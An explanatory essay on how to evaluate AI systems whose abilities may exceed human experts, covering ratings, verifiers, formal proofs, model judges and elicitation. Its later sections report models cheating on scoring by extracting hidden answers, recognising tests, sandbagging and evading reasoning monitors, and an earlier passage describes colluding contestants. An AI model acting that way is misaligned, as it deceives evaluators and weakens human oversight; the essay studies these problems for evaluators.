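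Suppose one system gives a wrong total for a million numbers. Its opponent asks for the totals of the two halves. If these don't add up to the claimed total, the judge can see the error. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent can ask for the totals of its two halves. After about 20 steps, only one number is left to check. The judge can therefore catch the error without adding up a million numbers, as long as the opponent can tell which half is wrong at each step.

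*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to rank eight models in mathematics. One model writes a question and answers it. If a second model shows that the answer is wrong or the question is badly posed, the organisers drop the question. Otherwise the second model gives its own answer, and the first either accepts it or points out a specific error. Other models vote on whether the error is real, and if they disagree, people decide that one point. An answer counts as correct if nobody has shown that it is wrong.

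The rankings stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges, which suggests that a judge can be somewhat less capable than the contestants. But this works best when an error has a definite location, such as a false step in a proof, which a counterexample may refute. A bad business plan seldom has one faulty line. A judge who can't check a claim may also favor the contestant who argues better.

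Marro and colleagues drop disputes that the judges can't resolve with the effort allowed. These probably include many of the hardest disputes, so the ranking may leave out the questions that would best separate the strongest systems.

### What a relative rating cannot tell us

Elo predictions depend only on the gap between two ratings. If all systems improved by the same amount, their ratings could stay the same, and a regulator who watched only the ratings would miss the improvement. The ratings also don't show how far the systems are above or below humans unless humans take part in the contests.

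The same rating lead can matter a lot in one kind of contest and hardly at all in another. Suppose a system that defends computer networks has a 200-point lead over one that attacks them, and so wins 76% of their contests. If the attacker can try ten times and the attempts are independent, it has a 94% chance of getting in at least once. If the defender leads by 800 points, that chance is about 10%. In chess, a human who loses every game to two engines has little reason to care which of them is 200 points stronger.

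Like an item response scale, a rating can't show how far ahead a system is if it always wins. A record of 100 wins in 100 games is consistent with a lead of 600 points or 6,000. SepaRank has a similar weakness. A question that only the proposer can answer adds nothing to the proposer's score, because all the others report 0.5. On other models' questions, a slightly better system and a vastly better one could both reach a loss close to zero.

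Contestants may also make the same mistakes, since their developers train them in similar ways on much of the same text. If all five SepaRank solvers give the same wrong answer with 95% confidence, the variance is zero, just as if they had all been right. MathDuels uses its checking model only when a solver's answer differs from the author's. If the author and all the solvers make the same mistake, the problem counts as easy.

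Henniger and Poesia tested whether models were better at solving puzzles from their own lab and found no advantage. This suggests that similarities between a lab's models don't skew the contest, but the method can't detect mistakes shared by models from every lab. Finding those requires evidence from outside the contest, such as an experiment or a formal proof.

Collusion would defeat SepaRank's protection against private questions. Suppose the proposer and one of the five solvers have agreed that the answer is A whenever the question starts with a vowel. The accomplice reports 1 and the others report 0.5. The proposer earns 0.16 when it should earn nothing. The accomplice loses nothing, while the others lose 0.25 each. Two copies of one model might do the same without agreeing to, if they tend to make the same arbitrary choices. Testers can look for pairs that do suspiciously well on each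 other's questions, but a careful pair could cheat too rarely to stand out.

### Fixed reference players

Testers can give a relative scale a fixed point by keeping some players unchanged. Henniger and Poesia chose Claude Haiku 4.5 because its name came first alphabetically and set its rating at 1000, while Xu and colleagues set Grok 4.1 Fast at 1500. The numbers are arbitrary, but ratings stay comparable over the years only if the same version of the reference model keeps playing, with the same tools and computing budget.

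A single reference player soon becomes too weak, because a system rated 800 points higher scores 99% against it. Testers need a ladder of reference players spaced about 200 points apart, and they have to add a new one at the top as the best systems improve. A ladder covering 1,200 points has six steps, and if each step has an independent error of about 20 points, the error over the whole ladder is about 50 points. A regulator would have to store its own copies of these models, since companies withdraw old ones. It should also keep some of them secret so that developers can't train a system specifically to beat them.

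Testers can connect the ladder to people by having them compete against the models on the lowest steps, as the Swedish association did in 2000. Old models are still useful for this even in fields where the newest ones always beat people. Every step up adds error, and a rating "1,000 points above the best human" would be predicted from results on the lower steps rather than measured in matches against people.

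Stronger systems can also help check a rating scale afterwards. Regan and Haworth used a strong engine to assess moves from human chess tournaments between 1976 and 2009 and found that ratings had inflated little or not at all, contrary to what many people suspected. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess endings with seven pieces or fewer, so testers can count an engine's mistakes in those endings without an opponent.

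*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes an anchor that doesn't need reference players. A weak model generates problems and grades their difficulty in bits, on a scale fixed before any system can solve them. Small language models can verify even very hard problems, and a contestant's ability can range from zero to infinity. If tournament contestants also took this exam, their scores in bits would rise when the whole field improved, even if their relative ratings stayed the same. Researchers would still have to test whether systems that score higher on these problems also get better at other work, such as designing drugs.

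## Scoring work that nobody could have done, and answers nobody can mark

When experts can no longer tell who was right, the other ways of checking are much better in some fields than in others. A computer can verify a proof that no mathematician could have written, but there is no comparable check for strategic advice.

### When checking is easier than doing

A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians had long looked for one without success. A laptop can check a candidate almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 a researcher from Anthropic reported a solution and credited three humans and Claude.

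Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* Open Problems is a set of questions that had resisted serious attempts to solve them. Each has a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions, so no human has to read the AI's work. The test also has no answer key for a model to memorise.

Few open problems fit this format, because most ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can inspect. Verifiers can also be faulty. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions. Some of the objects may not exist. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that Epoch AI estimates 10% to 40% of the problems are unsolvable in the required form, so even a perfect system might score only 60%.

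UQ, which Nie, Liu and colleagues released in 2025, covers more subjects with a weaker check. It consists of 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. Other language models screen the answers, on the theory that a model can often reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer itself. People then examine the answers that pass. When UQ was released, the best model passed the screen on 15% of the questions.

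For general mathematical statements, the strongest check is a formal proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, however ingenious the proof is.

An AI agent could still try to cheat by filling a gap with Lean's placeholder for unfinished work, adding the conclusion as an axiom, or redefining a term so that the claim becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with a checker called Comparator. It compiles the submission in a sealed environment, compares the statement and all the definitions it depends on with trusted copies, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and replays the whole proof through the kernel.

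Comparator can't detect a question that was badly translated into formal language. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version omitted "greater than 2", a system could disprove it in one line, since 2 is a counterexample. Real cases are subtler. One problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős used the word "density", which has several technical meanings. An AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version is still open.

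Formal proofs also require work that has little to do with mathematical insight. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the argument relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A system could find a correct proof and still fail the test because it couldn't finish translating it into Lean.

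The First Proof project uses human referees to avoid this problem. Its contributors supply problems they have solved but never published. In the second round, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Referees can judge originality and clarity as well as correctness, but each new system needs another round of refereeing, and referees can pass only proofs they can follow.

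### What one solved problem measures

In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the results on Genewein and colleagues' list. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. That month the two companies also released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported. VP ≠ VNP means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers.

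Each result is a lower bound on what the system could do with the help and computing power it had. The number of years a problem stayed open is an imperfect measure of its difficulty, because it partly reflects where people happened to look. Researchers posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days, according to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed.

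Proof length is no better a guide. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank from 17 million lines to 76,000 within five days, according to the mathematician Michael Rubinstein.

The results also differ in how much people contributed. Alpöge, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, said he guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis until Claude far outpaced him near the end. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model had no human input when it found the core algorithm for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a strong mathematician and an AI can do together, and the refutation of what an AI can do largely alone.

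Often nobody can separate the human contribution from the AI's. When a team solved one of the Open Problems, about a symmetry group called M23, one member said it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between human and AI reasoning. Epoch AI at first classed this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. The label is also useful for safety, because somebody who misuses an AI system will be guiding it too.

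Announcements also leave out failures. The mathematician Terence Tao made this objection in a 2026 lecture, where he also complained about undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and overlap with earlier literature. The 706 results that OpenAI released at once would imply a much higher success rate if its systems had attempted 1,000 problems than if they had attempted 100,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős so that a system's successes could be measured as a share of the problems it attempted. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the 68 he thought hardest and most interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, without human help, within $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

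A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model family has reached 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of extremely hard problems with known answers. This test can therefore still measure improvement that the older one no longer can.

A difference between 3% and 0% is weak evidence on its own, because a model that could solve 3% of such problems on average would still solve none of 68 about one time in eight. The repeated attempts are more convincing, because Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, for less than $300 each time.

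With larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems, succeeding in two of four attempts at one and in one of three at each of the others. These solutions cost between $363 and $1,384. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. In total, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 and solved five problems, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Counting only the successful attempts would have put the price at a few hundred dollars.

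The choice of problems biases the score downwards. Bloom roughly estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. These would have been natural candidates for the list, but Bloom could choose only problems that AI hadn't solved. The zeros for older models therefore don't mean that those models couldn't solve any problem at this level.

A solved problem is also hard to reuse, because later models may learn the published solution in training. Testers can fairly compare only models trained before it was published. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* therefore uses the whole list as the measure, since the share of a fixed set that systems solve can be tracked over time. Tracking that share requires a record of failures, but Epoch AI stopped displaying failed attempts at its Open Problems in June 2026. It also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI has bought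 it. A buyer could make any number of private attempts and announce only those that passed, so the announced solutions would be real but wouldn't show the success rate.

A useful scale would report how many problems on a fixed list a system solves at each of several budgets, with several attempts per problem. The list would need regular additions, and its curators would have to accept that they will sometimes misjudge a problem. The first Open Problem that AI solved was a 2019 conjecture whose authors had tried several times to prove it, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI later removed it from the set as not notable enough.

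### Questions generated by rule

Unsolved problems run out, and nobody knows beforehand how hard they are. A program can instead generate any number of new questions and control their difficulty. SuperARC, which a team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, takes this approach. It defines the complexity of something as the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is also the idea behind Legg and Hutter's weights.

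A very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print a million random digits. Finding a short program for a sequence means finding its pattern, and the program can then predict how the sequence continues. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Zenil compares this with the history of science, in which a few laws replaced long tables of where the planets had been.

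Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the correct answers into three groups. Some models simply copied out the sequence. Others listed the positions of the 1s, which is copying in another form. Any other correct formula counted as real abstraction. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

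where ρ₁ is the share of real abstractions, ρ₂ the share of position lists and ρ₃ the share of copies. Each δ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the formulas in that group are simple compared with the sequences.

| System | Wrong | Copies | Position lists | Real abstractions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.042 |
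| Claude 3.7 | 19% | 0% | 81% | 0% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 80% | 0% | 14% | 6% | 0.033 |
| Gemini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.008 |

ChatGPT-4.5 reproduced every sequence but scored 4% of the maximum. Claude 3.7 was right four times as often as Claude 3.5 but got the same score, because each of the older model's few real abstractions counted ten times as much as a position list. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report that newer models often did worse than older ones, and Zenil attributes this to companies optimising for tests based on human abilities. For the two Claude models, at least, the comparison depends on the weights, and Claude 3.7 would have been clearly ahead if position lists had counted for a fifth of a mark instead of a tenth.

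The perfect score in the first row is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers' method runs a huge number of small programs and records what each one prints, so it can find programs that produce a given short sequence. The researchers use the same method to estimate complexity when they score the models, and they say in the paper that it excels by design.

Some of the low-scoring answers may be the best possible. There are 1,024 ten-digit binary sequences but only 127 possible programs of six digits or fewer, so at most one sequence in eight can be shortened by four digits or more. When a sequence has no shorter description, no answer is better than copying it out, but the scoring rule gives that answer at most a hundredth of a mark.

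Models scored much higher on sequences of ordinary whole numbers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think the models remembered familiar sequences and their formulas, so they based the main results on binary ones. That is plausible, but whole-number sequences may also contain more structure to find.

The published table covers models from 2024 and early 2025, long before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. A current system that can write and run code could search through small programs in a similar way, and its score might depend mostly on whether the testers gave it that tool. Zenil told Nautilus he was surprised by how far language models had come without such help, though he remains sceptical that they do any higher-level reasoning.

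The underlying idea could still produce a good open-ended test without these weights, because anybody can run a program and count its length. If one system finds a 400-digit program for a sequence, and the shortest that any other system or person has found is 600 digits, it has found a pattern that they missed. A marker can confirm this without understanding the pattern. Researchers would then have to find out whether skill at finding short programs predicts skill at anything else.

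### When the world answers later

In medicine, policy and most experimental science, there is a right answer, but it takes time to find out. Suppose 20% of patients with a disease relapse within a year under the best doctors, and an AI system's treatment advice would cut that to 15%. A trial that randomly assigns patients to the system or the doctors needs about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If recruitment takes six months and follow-up takes a year, the result arrives after 18 months. If METR's trend held, time horizons would have grown 32-fold by then.

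Small improvements are much harder to detect. If the system only lowered the rate from 20% to 19%, each group would need almost 25,000 patients. Comparing two systems that are both better than doctors could easily require a trial of that size, because there may be little room left for improvement.

Testers can shorten the wait by choosing work that produces results quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) does this for experimental research on AI. A model receives one of eight open-ended research problems and repeatedly designs experiments. A separate coding agent carries them out, so that differences in programming skill don't affect the result. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

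The score is a compute multiplier, so a researcher who reaches the best expert's result with half as much experimental computing scores 2. It is based on results, so nobody had to judge whether the experiments looked clever. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

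Sherburn found that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, at a steady pace. Both figures come from the same runs, so a regulator would need to decide in advance which matters. The method is also limited to questions that 40 hours on one chip can help answer, so it can't show whether a model would choose a good ten-year research programme.

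Faster substitutes for a slow outcome introduce their own errors. *TastyBench* measures research judgement by asking models which papers will gather citations fastest. The models did badly, and *TastyBench* concludes that they lack superhuman research taste, but it adds that citations are probably a flawed measure of taste. A paper can collect citations because its subject is fashionable.

Slow outcomes are still worth collecting. A regulator could have each new system make sealed predictions about trials, experiments and public events, and score them as the results come in. The system would be out of date by the time the scores arrived, but the scores would show which quick tests from the same month had predicted real success. The regulator could then rely more on those tests for the next system.

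### Answers that have to fit together

Even when no outcome will ever show whether an answer is right, evaluators can check whether a system's answers contradict each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed asking a system related questions whose answers must obey a logical rule. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would get worse over time, which is impossible. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

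These checks can also put a minimum on the size of an error. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%. Compared with any pair that does, at least one of the system's estimates is off by ten percentage points or more, and we can tell this without knowing anything about the law.

A follow-up by Paleka and colleagues, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measures such contradictions by the profit a bettor could make from them. If the system offered to buy bets at those prices, a bettor could sell it both bets for a total of $1.20 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened. In their tests, forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to prove more accurate once the outcomes were known, so consistency is a useful early signal of accuracy, at least for those kinds of system.

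Consistent answers can still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question will never contradict itself about whether something will or won't happen, but its answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A system with a coherent but false theory of how economies work would also make economic forecasts that fit together. If developers train systems to pass these checks, consistency may become a weaker sign of accuracy, because it is easier to make answers agree than to make them right. Testers should ask related questions in separate sessions so that the system can't look back at its earlier answers.

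### Whether models can serve as judges

If models could judge work reliably, they could mark far more of it than people can. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, where good outcome measures are scarce. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

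Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs whose proposals one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. Other researchers' scores matched these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang reported a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the models means little. But the scores are low enough to show that these models can't yet replace experienced researchers in choosing between safety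 proposals.

Part of the failure comes from an identifiable bias, which is easier to fix than a lack of judgement. The researchers and the models got the same instructions not to focus on how well each proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

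Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. This consistency check needs no expert, because the order doesn't affect which proposal is better. Models whose probabilities changed more also tended to match the experts less often.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test gave nobody enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did do better with more effort, scoring 48% on its lowest effort setting and 60% on its highest.

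A superhuman judge would also be hard to recognise from its score on TASTE. If each pair has a right answer and researchers make independent mistakes, their 77% agreement with one another implies that they are right about 87% of the time. A judge that was always right would therefore match their choices about 87% of the time. That is only ten points above the human figure, a gap about as large as the margin of error for a single model. If the researchers share mistaken beliefs about what makes good research, a better judge might score below them.

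The contrast with TasteVal is therefore hard to interpret. Models beat experts when experiments decided the result, but fell well short of them when expert preferences decided it. Designing an experiment is a different skill from choosing a research direction, and models may really be worse at the second. Funding both proposals in a sample of the TASTE pairs would help settle this by showing whether the experts' choices usually led to better research. If they did, the experts' preferences would be a sound standard for testing AI judges; if not, a model's disagreement with them would count for much less.

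Until somebody does this, testers should use a model as a judge only for kinds of decision where they have checked its judgments against real outcomes. Screening out broken questions or locating a disputed step in a proof may qualify soon, but deciding which of two research plans will make AI safer does not. For each kind of work, the table gives the best check that doesn't depend on a model judge.

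| Kind of work | Strongest check available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a mathematical statement | Formal proof, replayed through the kernel | The formal statement may not match the intended one |
| Finding an object, such as a matrix or a faster program | Run a verifier or measure the result | The verifier may be faulty, or the object may not exist |
| Finding the rule behind generated data | Run the proposed program and count its length | Skill at this may not carry over to other work |
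| Research with quick experiments | Results achieved within a fixed computing budget | Leaves out slow or expensive research |
| Forecasts and medical treatment | Sealed predictions and randomised trials | The answer may come after the system is out of date |
| Strategy and choice of research direction | Consistency checks, plus experts' choices after discussion | Answers can agree with each other and with experts and still be wrong |

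## Making sure a score shows what the system can do

Even with perfect marking, a test score reflects only what a system did during the test. Solving a problem shows that the system can solve it, but a system that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had too little time, the wrong tools or unclear instructions. A score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and testers call the work of raising that bound elicitation.

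### How testers raise the bound

Evaluators usually start with the system's tools, such as a way to run code or search the web, and its instructions. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a case in which the instructions determined how well AI agents estimated redshifts, which astronomers use to work out galaxies' distances. A score of 1 meant perfect estimates, 0 meant estimates no better than always giving the average, and a negative score meant worse than that. When agents got no extra information, longer runs lowered the mean score from −0.43 to −0.71, probably because the agents spent the time pursuing a wrong approach. When they got a description of the interface, longer runs raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. When they got the full protocol, every run matched the reference result and extra time made no difference.

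Somebody who saw only the first group's results would have concluded that the agents couldn't do the task and that more computing made them worse. But giving agents the protocol also changes what the test measures, because they no longer need to find a method themselves. Testers should report results with and without the protocol, since some users will know the method and others won't. They should also use practice tasks to choose their prompts. If they choose prompts by how well they do on the real questions, the score will partly reflect luck.

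Further training can raise the bound more. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal counts as a failure even if the model could have answered correctly. For METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI also supplied a "railfree" version, presumably one without such refusals. Training on similar tasks can also bring out skills that prompting misses. Testers can train a model on examples of expert work within the human range, but few examples exist above it, so there they mostly have to reward the model for results that a computer or an experiment can confirm. Elicitation is therefore weakest for work that is also hardest to score.

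Testers can also allow several attempts. A system with a 20% chance of solving a problem has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The higher figure is the right one if the user can tell which attempt worked, as a hacker can when a break-in succeeds. A patient given ten different diagnoses doesn't know which to believe.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this difference from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions raised the score by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point gain relied on lenient scoring, which counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, including one the model later replaced.

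### Plotting score against cost

McFadyen and colleagues also gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger computing budgets than usual. They counted the budgets in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The gains are averages over the six models.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
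| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, so the gain is between one and two extra problems per model. The programming tests could show little gain because their usual budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more surprising, since over 600 times the usual budget barely helped.

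A single system's score can also vary widely with its budget and with how success is counted. When one success per problem was enough, GPT-6 Astra's score on the Erdős problems rose from 3% to 7% with larger budgets, but its average success rate per attempt works out at under 5%. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea.

A curve of success rate against budget shows more than any single figure. Testers run every task several times at the highest practical budget and record how much each run had used when it first reached a correct answer. The curve shows the share of runs that had succeeded within each budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, favours applying lower budgets afterwards in this way because it compares them on the same model, test and run. A system may work differently when told its budget is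 small, so a few runs with a real low limit are also worth doing.

The slope at the end of the curve shows whether the budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it by taking the gain between half the budget and the full budget and converting it to points per tenfold increase in budget. If a system scores 47% at 5 million tokens and 50% at 10 million, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. They treat a curve as nearly flat when the slope is below 1. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models still had slopes above 1 at 50 million tokens, so even those scores were only lower bounds.

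A small fixed budget can also hide progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving. But using more tokens doesn't guarantee a better result. In a test of defensive security work, *Beyond Success Rate* found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

Curves in dollars are easier to compare with real use. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 of AI agents' work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A test with a $300 limit is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task drops at least fourfold a year, so a solution that costs $1,400 now would cost $350 or less a year later.

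The same chart can also show human performance. METR (2026) usually draws an AI agent's curve flattening sooner than a person's, so an agent could do better than a person on a budget of $100 but worse on a budget of $100,000.

### When the system is a team

A large budget can also pay for many copies that work together, and a test of one copy may not show what the team can do. Genewein and colleagues list large groups of cooperating agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies for every one they can run today. Companies already sell systems that work as small teams. According to R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark by itself and 91.9 in a mode that divides the work among subagents.

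So far, researchers have mostly found that the gains from adding copies fade quickly. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that when identical copies vote on an answer, accuracy rises with the first few and then almost stops rising. The copies tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.2, a standard formula makes ten copies worth about 3.6 independent ones and a hundred worth about 4.8, with a limit of 5 however many are added. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate whether a particular team has a limit like this or would keep improving as it grows.

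Adding agents can also make a system perform worse. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance typically peaked at some team size and then fell, while token use grew with the square of the number of agents. On logical reasoning, going from one agent to eight cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 27%. On research tasks, larger teams generally did better in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), though with one model a team of three beat a team of five. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups and found that coordination helped less when a single agent was already strong, and that errors spread more when no central agent checked the work.

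These teams were small, and many of the tasks were questions that one agent could answer alone. But searching ten thousand programs for security flaws splits into separate jobs, so ten thousand copies of an agent might finish nearly ten thousand times as fast as one. The published results therefore can't rule out large gains from large teams.

Testers could run the same task with 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies of a system, first with a fixed total budget and then with a fixed budget per copy. The fixed total shows whether money is better spent on one copy or many, a choice that *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) analyses mathematically. The runs with a fixed budget per copy show what a rich user could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues have data for the simplest case, where copies work separately and only one has to get the right answer. Splitting the full budget ten ways raised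 the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it lowered the scores of three of the newest models, which made better use of one long run.

### Leaked questions and faulty scoring

Scores can also be too high. If a test's questions and answers get into the training data, a model may remember them. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of FrontierMath's public problems. Companies can also train a model on the kinds of task in a test, which improves it at those tasks but makes its score a poorer guide to how well it does others. *AI in 2025* calls that year's apparent progress an unknown mixture of real improvement, hidden leakage and training for benchmarks.

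New private questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones help testers detect memorisation. If a model scores 90% on the old questions and 75% on the new ones, it has probably memorised some of the old ones. Training aimed at that kind of question would raise both scores, so testers need unfamiliar kinds of task to detect it.

A system may also exploit a fault in the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

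| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first rule can be too strict, because a system that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The second removes several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the third credits the system with work it didn't do. METR considers none of the results robust, but it still concluded from other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgement, but a regulator would need more, since the scores came from the company under examination and a trend can't reveal a sudden jump. Repairing the tasks and running them again would be better.

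### Systems that recognise a test

Some systems can detect when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and got around it by using the reasoning the test was meant to measure.

Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's evaluations. The true rate of recognition could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Researchers can measure the ability to recognise tests separately by asking models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Models do this better than chance, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which extends the method to newer systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are. The problem seems to be growing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2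 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

There is less evidence of deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. METR says only that capable models "may" hold back on capability tests. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one test for sandbagging, but in about 70% of the samples where it tried, it was completely wrong about what the test measured. METR judged in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) bases this on an AI review of the model's written reasoning and cites OpenAI's answers to a checklist as further support. Such reviews are becoming less reliable, because in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

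Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra was effectively sandbagging in biology, where OpenAI's tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra but one outside group found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain the conflicting results. A lack of visible test awareness is just as hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes GPT-5.6 Sol as unusually unaware of being tested, but Forkast thinks the model has learned not to reveal its awareness.

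Sandbagging is worse for a measurement than chance error. Chance error shrinks as testers add more runs, but a system that holds back every time will score low however often they repeat the test. Sandbagging also makes the system look weaker than it is, which is more dangerous than making it look stronger when people use the score to decide which safeguards it needs.

Experts can often tell when a system is underperforming on tasks they do well themselves. A programmer would find it odd if a system that had just written a compiler couldn't fix a simple bug. But experts no longer know what to expect when a system's abilities exceed the human range. Suppose the best human team finds 10 flaws in a program, and a system reports 12 when it could have found 40. Testers would record a superhuman result and have no reason to look further.

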